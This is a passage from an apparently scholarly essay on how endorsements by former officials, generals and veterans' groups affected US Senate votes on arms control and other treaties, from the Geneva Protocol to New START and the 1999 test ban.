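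Former presidents also lobbied in private. Lott told Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, that Ford and Bush had called him at seven in the morning on 17 April to ask for his vote. He announced a date for the Senate's vote that day, though he had been bargaining with the White House for months.

### Dole's reversal

Dole changed sides even more publicly than the generals did. He had led the Senate's Republicans until the summer of 1996, and his letter that September helped stop the treaty. He wrote that a chemical weapons ban had to be "effectively verifiable and genuinely global", and promised to negotiate a better one if he became president.

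Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, later told the Senate that Dole reconsidered after running into Rowny in the coffee shop of the Watergate Hotel. Rowny urged him to hear the case for the treaty again, Dole agreed, and Robert Bell of the White House staff briefed him. At noon on 23 April, the day before the vote, Dole appeared at the White House and said he would vote for the treaty if he were still a senator. John McCain, a Republican supporter of the treaty, was so eager to spread the news that he interrupted the Senate's debate.

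Dole said the 28 conditions in the Senate's resolution had dealt with his main concerns. Smithson calls this explanation transparent, since the conditions did not change the treaty's text. They also could not make the treaty global, as Dole had demanded in September. Helms said they only added "sweetener to hemlock". But the conditions let Dole change his position without admitting that he had been wrong.

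The election may also help explain the change. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a politician can oppose a treaty either because it seems unsafe or because its defeat would embarrass a president of the other party, and observers can't tell which from the politician's behaviour. In September 1996 Dole was running against Clinton, so both motives were possible. By April he had lost the election and had little to gain from embarrassing Clinton.

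Commentators said that Dole's endorsement had swung the Senate in favour of the treaty. They could be right, since ten to fifteen Republicans, enough to change the outcome, had still not declared a position on 22 April. Lott also began to speak more warmly about the treaty within hours of Dole's announcement. But he told reporters the next morning that his thinking had been affected by Clinton's written promise about withdrawal, which reached him after Dole spoke. Republican leaders had decided not to take a formal count of their members before or after the announcement, so it is impossible to say how many votes Dole moved. His endorsement probably carried more weight with Republicans than an eighteenth commander's would have, because he had led the party into opposing the treaty.

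### The New START campaign

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and restored inspections, which had ended when an earlier treaty expired in December 2009. Kreps and colleagues consider its terms similar to those of a treaty that George W. Bush signed and the Senate approved 95 to 0 in 2003, though the new inspection rules gave senators more to examine.

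Obama had a credibility problem that Bush did not. He had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that a president with that philosophy would negotiate poorly. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best possible deal.

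Respected Republicans could help with that problem, and several testified early. On 29 April Schlesinger, who had fought the chemical weapons treaty thirteen years earlier, told the Foreign Relations Committee that it was "obligatory" for the United States to ratify New START. Baker, Scowcroft and Henry Kissinger, who had been secretary of state under Nixon and Ford, spoke in its favour in May and June. So did Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's former national security adviser. Supporters then began to publish joint statements.

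| Date in 2010 | Endorsement | Number of names | Organiser or funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Advertisement in *Politico*, a newspaper widely read in Congress | 30 | Partnership for a Secure America, with money from Ploughshares Fund |
| 14 July | Letter from former strategic commanders to leaders of two Senate committees | 7 | None named in the letter |
| 19 July | Launch of the Consensus for American Security | More than 30 | American Security Project, with support from Ploughshares Fund |
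| 28 September | Letter from the Consensus to the Senate's party leaders | 43 | The same |
| 2 December | *Washington Post* article by Republican former secretaries of state | 5 | Not known |
| By 16 December | Statements by George H. W. Bush and Condoleezza Rice | 2 | Not known |

Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that pays for work to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, says in *Senators Highlight Bipartisan Support for New START* that it paid for the Partnership for a Secure America to organise and advertise the June statement. The Partnership promotes cooperation between the parties on foreign policy. About half of the thirty signatories had won office as Republicans or held senior posts under Reagan or one of the Bushes. They included Powell, George Shultz, who had been Reagan's secretary of state, and Howard Baker, a former senator from Tennessee who had opposed SALT II. The signatories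 said that New START would neither constrain missile defences nor weaken the American arsenal, two of Republican senators' main concerns.

The seven commanders had more specialised authority because they had run the nation's strategic nuclear forces. Between them they had held the top posts from 1981 to 2004, except for four years around the turn of the century. Kristensen (2010), of the Federation of American Scientists, published their letter and remarked that nobody could accuse them of being "peaceniks". The commanders conceded that the treaty did not limit short-range nuclear weapons or total stockpiles, but argued that inspectors could count the warheads on individual Russian missiles, which satellites could not. Such an admission can make an endorsement more believable, because someone who only wanted to sell the treaty might have left it out. Serving commanders, including the Joint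 Chiefs, also backed the treaty, but senators could expect that from officers who worked for the president.

The Consensus for American Security included retired officers and civilian officials. The American Security Project, a think tank, ran the group and bought advertisements. Ploughshares Fund's *Consensus of Military and National Security Experts Call for Senate to Ratify* acknowledges the foundation's support. In September the group asked the Senate's leaders for a vote before the end of the year, noting that American teams had been unable to inspect Russian nuclear forces for 297 days. One of the signatories was General McPeak, who had previously signed statements opposing one arms control treaty and supporting another.

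These lists were only partly independent of one another. Ploughshares Fund's *Military and National Security Leaders Tell Senate to Ratify New START Quickly* (2010) attributes the September letter to 43 leaders but prints only 42 names. Five of the 42, including Shultz and Albright, had also signed the June statement. Two others were Joe Cirincione, president of Ploughshares Fund, and Janne Nolan, who worked for the American Security Project. Another five signed *Russia's Unmonitored Nuclear Arsenal Makes America Vulnerable* (Castellaw, Kerrick and colleagues, 2010), a separate letter from fifteen retired officers calling for ratification by the end of 2010.

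The former officials had their own reasons to support the treaty, and a foundation that works against nuclear weapons paid to advertise their views. The money affected which opinions senators saw, and how often. The foundation had little influence of its own with sceptical Republicans, so it made sense for it to pay to publicise people who had more.

Some of this support was also less surprising than it looked. Powell had endorsed Obama for president in 2008. Shultz and Kissinger, together with the Democrats William Perry and Sam Nunn, had called for a world free of nuclear weapons in 2007. A sceptical Republican could therefore discount their support more easily than Schlesinger's or Scowcroft's.

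Lists of endorsers also hide differences in enthusiasm. The Arms Control Association's *Why New START is Essential to U.S. National Security* (2010), a collection of endorsements by a group that favours such treaties, quotes Kissinger calling New START a "modest step forward". James Baker said only that it "appears" to go in a direction that could improve security. The collection also quotes William Cohen, a former Republican senator and Clinton's defence secretary, who said the treaty was "not that much of a substantive cut". Cohen thought it significant mainly for its appearance and for cooperation with Russia, but he is listed alongside Schlesinger.

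By December, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Military Leaders and Bipartisan National Security Officials Overwhelmingly Support New START* (2010) cited a secretary of state or defence from every administration since Nixon's. The range is impressive, but the association collected only supporters, so its list can't show how former officials divided overall. One prominent opponent was John Bolton, George W. Bush's former under secretary of state for arms control, who argued against New START in the press.

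### Thirteen Republican votes

The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans, a third of those present, voted for it. The treaty would have failed if seven of them had voted no.

This was weak support by the standards of earlier treaties. In the table of votes compiled by Kreps and colleagues, 88 percent of Republicans backed the original START treaty of 1991. Campaigns collect more endorsements when they are short of votes, so a long list may be a sign that a treaty was already in trouble. The weak support therefore does not show that endorsements put Republicans off.

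At least two senators cited the endorsements publicly. On the morning the June advertisement appeared, Robert Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, held it up while chairing a hearing on the treaty. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, read it aloud and entered it into the record, calling it "a strong argument". But Casey belonged to the president's party and Lugar was one of the treaty's main champions, so the advertisement did not change either man's position. They used it to persuade others, as the organisers wanted.

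Undecided Republicans seem to have paid closer attention to a colleague, Jon Kyl of Arizona. Kyl had opposed arms control treaties for years, and the administration contacted him at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee said of him, "when he talks, we listen." Kyl withdrew his support in November, and the administration turned to Bob Corker, also of Tennessee, as its main Republican endorser in the Senate. Alexander and Corker both voted for the treaty even though Kyl had withdrawn his support.

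Former officials may have helped persuade Corker and Alexander, Tennessee's two senators. Howard Baker, who had represented the state in the Senate for eighteen years, had signed the June statement. But Obama had also promised to spend $85 billion over ten years on maintaining warheads and modernising the plants that make them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Case for New START Builds; Skeptics Miss the Mark* (2010). Corker and Alexander could have voted yes because of the money, because of Baker, or because they thought the treaty sound. Timing also mattered, because the vote took place before most of the Republicans elected in November had taken their seats.

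Kreps and colleagues describe the search for outside endorsers as part of a scramble after Kyl's withdrawal, but the dates suggest that most of the search came earlier. James Baker and Scowcroft had testified by 10 June, and the campaign had three collective endorsements by the end of July. Even the December article was written mostly by people who had already spoken for the treaty: Kissinger, Shultz, Baker and Powell. The fifth writer was Lawrence Eagleburger, briefly secretary of state under the first President Bush.

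"Why New START Deserves GOP Support", by former officials who had served the last five Republican presidents, was new mainly in addressing Republicans. Senators had heard these officials' opinions months before, so if the article changed votes, it probably did so by making it more acceptable for Republicans to support a Democratic president's treaty.

### What experiments can show about senators

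In a real campaign, endorsements coincide with spending promises, deadlines and pressure from party leaders. Researchers can isolate the effect of endorsements by showing different ones to randomly chosen groups, but these experiments almost always test members of the public rather than senators.

*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) analysed nine such survey experiments, on issues including the rise of China, climate change, international institutions and the use of force. Respondents read a short description of an issue. Some then read that many experts held a particular view, with the experts described as Republicans, as Democrats, or without a party. Because the view was the same each time, any difference between these groups came from how the experts were described.

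At least one version changed opinion on every issue, but the most effective messenger varied. On issues where Republicans and Democrats differed little and many people had no opinion or disagreed with the experts, all three versions worked, and even experts from the other party could persuade people. On issues that already divided the parties, respondents resisted experts with no party label. Only messages with a party label had an effect, and they pushed Republicans and Democrats further apart.

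This may explain why earlier experiments seemed to conflict. In one that Guisinger and Saunders cite, an endorsement from Nobel-winning economists raised support for international trade. In another, about an imagined military intervention in South Korea, party cues changed people's views, while information about casualties had no statistically significant effect.

New START probably belonged to the first type among voters and the second among senators. A Pew survey in December 2010, which Kreps and colleagues quote, found that 52 percent of Americans had heard a little about the treaty and 31 percent nothing at all. A physicist with no party label might have been as persuasive as Kissinger to people who knew so little. Republican endorsers probably mattered more in the Senate, where the parties had already taken sides. This claim about senators is a guess, because the experiments did not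 include them.

Research on hawks has the same limitation and a second one. Goldfien reports that studies give considerable support to the idea that the public prefers cooperation with a rival when a hawkish leader carries it out. Those studies concern the leader who makes the agreement, whereas Schlesinger and Scowcroft endorsed someone else's. Goldfien's own evidence comes from two historical cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. Kreps and colleagues also tested their model with case studies.

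Senators might respond less to these endorsements than the public does. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) argues that if international bodies' endorsements of military action work by giving people information, they should have less effect on elites, who usually know more already. Goldfien similarly argues that when dictators answer to well-informed insiders, a hawk has no special ability to convince those insiders, because they can judge the facts for themselves.

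Many senators are not well informed about a given treaty. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, said in 1979, "SALT is incredibly complicated. It hurts your head." He added that most senators had no time to become experts and looked around for somebody they could trust. Endorsements should therefore matter more to other senators than to members of the armed services and foreign relations committees.

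Those colleagues may still prefer to trust one another. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, an article from a Harvard research centre, describes five experiments that compared the influence of elites with that of peers. Between 2014 and 2016, about 4,500 American adults read invented newspaper articles that were presented as real. The article notes that Americans consistently trust one another more than they trust the government. A senator's closest peers are other senators, as Alexander's remark about Kyl suggests.

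Experiments also don't capture much of the purpose of endorsements. A respondent reads one message and answers anonymously, while a senator sees competing lists of endorsers for months and then has to vote publicly. Endorsements can give the senator political cover for that public vote. This can change how the senator votes without changing what the senator thinks of the treaty, so a survey of opinions would not detect it.

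Testing the effect of endorsements on senators would be difficult even if they agreed to take part. Three days before the vote on the chemical weapons treaty, the White House counted twelve undecided Republicans. Suppose a researcher had shown the commanders' letter to only six of them, and it had raised those senators' chances of voting yes from 50 to 75 percent. That would be a very large effect, but the six who saw the letter would on average cast only one and a half more yes votes than the other six, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

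## Veterans as supporters and opponents

The retired commanders who endorsed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 spoke only for themselves, whereas a veterans' organisation such as the American Legion or the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW) represents its members and has local chapters, called posts, in every state. Senators may never meet the general who signed a letter, but they give speeches at the posts and know that the members vote.

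Generals and ordinary veterans also have different kinds of authority. Generals can judge whether an army needs a weapon, while ordinary veterans may have had it used against them, which gives them a moral standing that few senators care to challenge.

Even a large veterans' organisation may take a position on a treaty that many of its members disagree with or never hear of. Delegates at a national convention usually adopt the position, and officers in Washington then present it to Congress. These organisations work mainly on pensions and medical care, so a resolution may be all the help they give a treaty.

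### How the Geneva Protocol stalled

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (1969), who argued for joining it in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, explained that countries could still develop and make such weapons, and could use them against an enemy who had used them first. The United States had pressed for the ban on gas, and President Calvin Coolidge's administration expected the Senate to approve the Protocol easily. In March 1922 the Senate had approved a treaty with almost the same language on gas without a dissenting vote. That treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

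The Senate voted on the 1922 treaty seven weeks after it was signed, but did not debate the Geneva Protocol until December 1926, almost eighteen months after diplomats signed it. The administration did very little in the meantime to build support, while the protocol's opponents were more active. Meselson names the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Legion, the American Chemical Society and parts of the chemical industry as the organisers of the opposition. EBSCO, a reference publisher, adds the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons.

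The Chemical Warfare Service had made gas during the First World War and protected American troops against it. After the war, it faced abolition. *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (Faith 2010) describes how the service's leader, General Amos Fries, gathered a few former officers in September 1919 to run and finance a publicity campaign. Fries believed that a cause depended on "the appeal it makes to the average man."

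One of these officers, William Chadbourne, organised the Chemical Warfare Service Association, a veterans' group that lobbied Congress. Another, Charles Richardson, worked for a coal products company and used his contacts in the chemical industry to publicise the Service. In 1920 the Service became a permanent part of the Army. When the protocol reached the Senate six years later, Fries already had experience of a successful campaign and allies among veterans and manufacturers.

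At least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had worked in the Service during the war. At the society's meeting in Los Angeles in August 1925, less than two months after diplomats signed the protocol, more than a thousand members adopted resolutions calling the ban a danger to the country. The society then lobbied every senator. Companies also had a commercial interest in opposing the ban. American dye makers had asked Congress to protect them from German competition, partly by arguing that their plants could make gas in wartime, and a ban on gas would weaken that argument.

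In an earlier paper, also called *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, Meselson mentions another group, the National Association for Chemical Defense, which opponents formed specifically to prevent ratification. He calls it large and well organised, and says the protocol's supporters had nothing comparable.

### The claim that gas was humane

Opponents argued that gas was more humane than other weapons. Faith quotes the Army Surgeon General's figures, which show that 70,552 American soldiers suffered gas injuries in the war and that 1,221 of them, less than 2 percent, died. The Chemical Warfare Service used these figures throughout the 1920s to argue that gas put soldiers out of action but that most of them recovered.

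In November 1926 the Legion's national commander, Howard Savage, urged Coolidge to drop the protocol. *Poison Gas* (1926), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, says he put the death rate at 2 percent for gas casualties and 24 percent for casualties of other weapons. The 2 percent figure is so close to the Service's that the Legion may well have taken it from the Service's publicity. Savage said that no war could be humane, with or without gas. The Legion's legislative committee went further, calling gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare", as quoted in *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online exhibition.

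The Surgeon General counted only soldiers who reached a hospital, so his figures leave out men who died of gas on the battlefield. Fries had reason to suspect that the true death rate was higher. Faith found an abridged British report from February 1918, with Fries's name on it, that drew on interviews with German prisoners. It suggested that in some cases a quarter or more of the German soldiers injured by gas had died.

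Even so, the missing deaths are unlikely to account for the whole difference. For the American death rate from gas to reach 24 percent, the hospital records would have to be missing about 20,700 gas deaths, nearly two fifths of all American battle deaths in the war. Gas probably killed a smaller share of the soldiers it injured than shells and bullets did.

The argument was weak because it treated survival as the only measure of cruelty. Major A. Reid Moir, a veteran, wrote to the *New York Times* in 1922 about men coughing up their damaged lungs and called gas "not far from 'hellish.'" Figures from soldiers with masks were also a poor guide to the danger for civilians without them. In *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927), a leaflet urging readers to write to their senators, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom asked what would happen when aircraft sprayed gas over New York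 or Paris.

Savage also told Coolidge that a nation fighting for its survival would use any effective weapon, whatever it had promised. This argument was harder to answer, since the protocol did not provide for inspections or penalties. He was wrong, however, to say that no other signatory had shown any inclination to ratify it, because France had ratified it in May.

### Pershing against the Legion

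The Senate debate opened with a letter from General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France. He wrote that allowing gas in any form would open the way to poisoning whole populations, and that he could not believe his country would fail to ratify the protocol. No retired officer had more prestige, but the senators who supported the protocol argued for it less strongly than he did. Meselson writes that they mostly corrected misunderstandings of the text and promised that the country could still prepare for gas warfare.

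The protocol's opponents had statistics and letters from military officers and veterans' organisations. James Wadsworth of New York, who chaired the Senate's military committee, said the figures proved that gas was "the least cruel of any in the last war". The protocol's supporters seemed unprepared to challenge him. They apparently lacked the votes, and the protocol went back to the Foreign Relations Committee without a vote.

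Hamilton Fish, a New York congressman who had helped write the preamble to the Legion's constitution, did not believe the Legion spoke for its members. He told the House in January 1927 that 90 percent of the members at any post would vote for the treaty. The figure was a guess, but his doubts were reasonable. Faith says soldiers' letters and memoirs are full of descriptions of the suffering gas caused, and that most Americans wanted to end its use. The Legion's claim to speak from experience was also weaker than its name suggested, because the Surgeon General's count of gas casualties comes to about 3.5 percent of the roughly two million Americans who served in France. If Fish was right, a senator who followed the Legion's advice was going against its members' wishes, but he could show its official letter to anyone who complained.

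Veterans may also have given senators a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do. In 1952 Benjamin Cohen, an American representative at the United Nations, blamed the Geneva Protocol's failure in the Senate on isolationism and fear of the League of Nations, which the United States had refused to join. The 1922 treaty came from a conference in Washington, but the League had convened the one in Geneva, which explains why senators became more suspicious of a ban they had already approved. The veterans could still have mattered, because a senator who disliked the League could cite their letters and say he was voting for national defence.

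President Harry Truman withdrew the protocol in 1947, along with several other old treaties. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that he would send it back to the Senate, and the next year the American Chemical Society reversed its position and supported him. By then the argument was about tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. The administration said the protocol did not cover them, and the Foreign Relations Committee refused to proceed on that basis.

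The dispute ended after President Gerald Ford agreed to give up most uses of tear gas and herbicides in war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Geneva Protocol* dates the Senate's consent to 16 December 1974, eight years after the debate over tear gas began in earnest at the United Nations and forty-eight years after the American Legion's campaign.

### Why veterans changed sides

The VFW had opposed the Geneva Protocol, but in 1997 it supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, a much stricter treaty. So did Vietnam Veterans of America and the Reserve Officers Association. The White House publicised such support in a news sheet of 20 February, which FAS lists as "Veterans, military groups endorse CWC". On 10 March Senator James Jeffords, a Vermont Republican, made a statement titled "Veterans Say 'Ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention'". Jeffords was among the most liberal Republicans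 and needed little persuading, but he could cite the endorsements to his colleagues.

The change came partly because rejecting the treaty would no longer preserve an American weapon. In 1926 a senator could believe that ratification would give up an American advantage in chemistry and industry. By 1997 Congress had long since given up the weapons, and the treaty would require other countries to do the same.

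The military no longer wanted chemical weapons either. Krepon and colleagues note that John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States could respond effectively to a chemical attack without using chemical weapons, and that the retired commanders agreed. In 1926 the Chemical Warfare Service, which needed gas to justify its existence, had encouraged veterans to defend the weapon. In 1997 no comparable part of the armed forces was campaigning to keep chemical weapons, and the large chemical companies had also changed sides.

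Veterans had also come to see themselves as likely victims of these chemicals. Vietnam Veterans of America had spent years seeking compensation for illnesses its members blamed on Agent Orange. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had ordered some of the spraying in Vietnam, believed it had caused the cancer that killed his son. In January 1997 he urged the Senate to approve the treaty in a *Washington Post* article that FAS lists as "A Needless Risk for US Troops".

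The Gulf War of 1991 made the danger seem more immediate. Shortly after the fighting ended, American soldiers blew up an Iraqi ammunition depot at Khamisiyah. The Pentagon acknowledged in June 1996 that the depot had held rockets filled with nerve gas, and by that autumn it said that some 20,000 troops might have breathed traces of it. Thousands of veterans were already reporting illnesses that doctors could not explain. The VFW said it believed that American troops had been exposed to poison gas in the Gulf, and hoped the treaty would prevent this from happening again.

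The nerve gases also made it much harder to call chemical weapons humane. Meselson estimated that these gases were several hundred times more poisonous than those of the First World War. A mask alone was no longer enough protection, because a drop on the skin could kill.

Opponents could draw a different lesson from Iraq, which joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931 but still used gas against Iran in the 1980s, much as Savage would have predicted. Many critics of the new treaty feared that it would make the United States less watchful, and veterans' groups had made a similar argument about preparedness in 1926. The treaty's inspections only partly addressed this objection, because inspectors could not visit countries that had not joined.

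It is hard to say how many votes the veterans' organisations won in 1997, because senators heard from them and the retired commanders at the same time, and their members' experience supported what the commanders were saying. The endorsements did at least deprive opponents of an argument that Wadsworth had been able to make by quoting veterans of the last war who opposed a ban. Helms instead had to explain why so many of their successors wanted one.

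### When veterans and Dole were not enough

On 4 December 2012 the Senate voted on the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a United Nations treaty under which countries agree to protect disabled people from discrimination. Although the treaty does not concern weapons, the vote is a test of how much veterans' support can help a treaty when the military has no stake in the outcome. American law already met most of the convention's standards. Supporters hoped that joining would help the United States persuade other countries to adopt similar standards, making it easier for disabled Americans to work and travel abroad.

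Many of those Americans were veterans. The VFW, Paralyzed Veterans of America and the Wounded Warrior Project all supported the treaty. So did Bob Dole, who had lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War. He was 89 and had recently been in hospital, but he came to the Senate chamber in a wheelchair so that senators would see him as they voted. The vote was 61 to 38, five short of the 66 needed with 99 senators voting. Only 8 of the 46 Republicans present voted yes. In 1997, after Dole endorsed the chemical weapons treaty, 29 of 55 Republicans voted for it.

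The strongest outside opposition came from home-schooling parents. The Home School Legal Defense Association warned that the treaty could let officials overrule parents of disabled children, citing a clause that makes the "best interests of the child" a primary consideration. Rick Santorum, a former Republican senator and presidential candidate with a disabled daughter, made the same argument in public, and home-schooling families called and wrote to their senators.

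Supporters replied that the United Nations committee overseeing the treaty could only make recommendations. The Senate's resolution of ratification also declared that the treaty alone would not be enforceable in American courts. Both points answered the legal argument well, but senators still had to explain a yes vote to worried parents and to Republicans who distrusted the United Nations.

The timing of the vote also hurt the disabilities treaty. In September, 36 Republican senators, more than the third of the Senate needed to block a treaty, had signed a letter opposing a vote on any treaty between the November election and the start of the new Congress. The letter gave them a reason to vote no without criticising disabled veterans. They had also seen that a reputation for compromise could endanger a Republican's seat. Richard Lugar, who had led the Republican effort for the chemical weapons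 treaty, lost his party's primary in May 2012. He voted for the disabilities treaty in his last weeks as a senator.

Jerry Moran of Kansas, who held Dole's old seat, announced his support for the treaty that spring but voted against it in December. The VFW's endorsement could protect him from a charge of neglecting veterans, but supporting a treaty that veterans wanted was unlikely to draw that charge. His critics would say that he had let the United Nations interfere with families, and veterans had no special authority on that subject. In 1997, by contrast, the main dispute was whether a treaty would make soldiers safer, so veterans' opinions bore directly on it.

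The home-schooling families also cared more about the result. They believed they could lose control of their children's education if the treaty passed. If it failed, most disabled veterans would still keep all their legal protections at home. A veterans' organisation might have matched the families' pressure by getting its local posts to call senators day after day, but members have less reason to call about a benefit they would notice only abroad.

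Veterans can more easily help defeat a treaty than pass one. In 1926 the veterans who wrote letters needed to reinforce the doubts of only a third of the Senate. In 2012 the treaty's supporters had to win two thirds, including senators whose voters were angry about an issue that veterans could not settle.

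## Opposing coalitions, and broad coalitions that lost

When the Senate voted on the disabilities treaty in 2012, its opponents needed 34 votes and its supporters needed 66. Opponents often need fewer than 34, because most treaties that fail never reach a vote. *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification* (Jeong 2020) counts only seven treaties that the Senate has rejected since it turned down the Treaty of Versailles in 1920. Many more have stalled. *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse 2015) examines 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and finds that about a quarter never completed the approval process.

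A single committee chairman can stall a treaty. In January 1998 Jesse Helms told President Clinton that the Foreign Relations Committee would hold no hearings on a treaty banning all nuclear tests until the president sent the Senate two other agreements, which Helms also disliked. Daryl Kimball, who then directed the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, writes in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that this stifled debate for well over a year. It also led many supporters to put off preparing, since they didn't expect a vote.

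A small group of senators can get a similar result by threatening a long debate. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that floor time is so scarce that a few determined opponents can make a treaty take up too much of it to be worth scheduling, even when more than two thirds of the Senate would vote for it. Party leaders would rather spend that time on a domestic bill that voters will notice. Richard Lugar complained in 2009 that the leaders of both parties had for this reason become reluctant to force an end to debate on treaties.

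### How opponents work

Opponents try to get commitments early, before supporters have made their case. A senator who has signed a letter against a treaty can't easily change position without explaining why. In 2012 opponents of the Law of the Sea Convention spent months circulating such a letter and collected 31 signatures. Private promises are less binding but have the advantage that the treaty's supporters may not know about them.

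Briefs give senators and their staff arguments to use. On 9 September 1999 the Center for Security Policy, which had sent the faxes against the chemical weapons treaty, organised a letter to the majority leader, Trent Lott, from 52 opponents of the test ban. Kimball found that senators who voted no made the letter's main arguments in their speeches during the October debate.

Moore's 1997 paper for the Heritage Foundation instead tried to change how uninterested senators vote by default. He compared a treaty to a constitutional amendment and asked whether senators would approve an amendment they had not read. On this view, a senator too busy to study a treaty should vote no. Supporters usually hope such a senator will follow the president, the generals or the committee.

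Opponents who raise sovereignty turn a technical agreement into a question of who governs Americans. In their letter, printed in TheBlaze's *No Backdoor Kyoto Protocol This Year* (2012), the 31 senators warned that "United States sovereignty could be subjugated in many areas to a supranational government". They added that compulsory dispute settlement might extend to law enforcement and business operations. Such claims are hard to refute because they concern what an international body might do years later. It is easier to check claims about burdens, as the chemical companies showed in 1997 by carrying the real forms around Senate offices.

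Threats in party primaries are much harder to document, partly because they can go unspoken. After the 2010 elections Michael Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center, wondered whether Republican senators opposed arms control because they thought partisanship would protect them from primary challenges. He was speculating about their motives and named no challenger. The best-documented punishment was the milder one Lott received after voting for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, when conservative activists denounced him in public. Two years later he helped defeat the test ban.

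### The groups that fought over SALT II

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which capped their long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Its best-known opponents belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which Paul Nitze, Eugene Rostow and other hawks had founded in 1976. The committee had fewer than two hundred members, but many were former senior officials and a good number were Democrats. Nitze had helped negotiate the first SALT agreements, so the treaty's supporters could not dismiss him as uninformed.

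The American Security Council, a conservative ally much larger than the committee, reached voters through mass mailings and a film, *The SALT Syndrome*, which local television stations broadcast. The committee could therefore concentrate on senators and journalists.

Americans for SALT, the main coalition supporting the treaty, had far less money than its opponents. It also had trouble exciting disarmament supporters, because many of them thought the treaty allowed too many weapons.

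The opponents' advantages may not have changed many senators' minds. Wayman (1985), in *Arms Control and Strategic Arms Voting in the U.S. Senate*, examined positions on defence and arms control from 1967 to 1983 and found that senators still in office at the end of the 1970s took the same side on SALT II as they had on limiting missile defences a decade earlier. If neither coalition changed their minds, the groups must have mainly influenced newer members or the timetable.

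SALT II failed because of its timing. The Senate had still not voted on the treaty when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Carter asked it to put the treaty aside in January 1980. Moore later reassured undecided Republicans that the senators who had opposed SALT II had not suffered politically at home.

### The test ban defeat of 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have banned the underground nuclear tests that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed. Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Its supporters soon had most of the kinds of endorsement that the winning campaign for the Chemical Weapons Convention had gathered in 1997. Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the test ban, as did the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories. More than 120 newspaper editorials favoured it and fewer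 than ten opposed it. Thirty-two Nobel laureates eventually endorsed it too.

Even the treaty's critics acknowledged this support. Kagan (1999), in *Senate Republicans' Finest Hour*, wrote that Republicans had voted no despite hostile media, a well-funded arms control "industry" and polls showing majority support. He had some reason to exaggerate the opposition they faced, since it made their vote look braver.

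Kimball gave the losing side's account. *The Right Thing for Our Country*, a Washington Examiner article by Matthew Rees, a reporter for the conservative *Weekly Standard*, describes how the other side won. Kimball and Rees disagree about whether the treaty deserved to pass, but they give much the same order of events.

| 1999 | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | Jon Kyl and Paul Coverdell canvass fellow Republicans and find as many as 30 opposed | Outside groups renew their efforts to get the Senate to act |
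| 20 July | | All 45 Democrats ask Lott for hearings |
| 14 September | 34 senators committed, according to Kyl | |
| 22 September | | Democrats and the White House agree to seek a resolution calling for a vote by March 2000 |
| End of September | 44 senators committed, according to Rees | |
| 1 October | Lott's final offer of a quick vote | Democrats accept it |
| Week of 4 October | | The president and cabinet start to campaign in earnest |
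| 13 October | 51 votes against | 48 votes for |

By 14 September, 34 senators had promised to vote no. Unless supporters changed one of their minds, they could get at most 66 votes, one too few. By the end of the month, that maximum had fallen to 56.

Kyl, an Arizona Republican, started canvassing after he learned in April that the administration was planning an international conference on the treaty for September. He expected a big campaign for ratification and wanted to be ready. He and Coverdell, of Georgia, prepared briefing books and brought in outside experts, including two retired weapons laboratory officials who flew in from Hawaii.

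James Schlesinger, the former defence secretary, was their most valuable expert. He spoke to Republican senators at a lunch on 21 September and later met privately for half an hour with Susan Collins of Maine, who was wavering. Lott said Schlesinger had influenced him more than anyone else.

Rees relies heavily on the people who ran this operation, who naturally thought it had worked. Their own figures suggest a more limited effect. If 30 Republicans were already against the treaty when Kyl and Coverdell first asked, the books and briefings can account for at most about 14 of the 44 commitments. But those 14 made an opposition that might have lost very unlikely to fail.

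Many senators also had a selfish reason to agree. Sixteen of the 17 Republicans facing re-election in 2000 indicated that they would be happy to see the treaty defeated in 1999, before it could become an issue in their campaigns.

Despite their advantage, Lott and Helms wanted 40 firm noes before they would allow a vote, because they remembered that some opponents of the chemical weapons treaty had given way to White House pressure.

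The treaty's supporters spent the summer demanding that the Senate take it up. Outside groups encouraged people to call their senators, pressed newspapers for editorials and gathered endorsements. In September Senator Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, threatened to sit on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and hold up other business until Republicans scheduled a debate. None of this showed how many Republicans would vote yes. At the meeting on 22 September, the supporters discussed whether Lott might call a vote at short notice and thought it unlikely.

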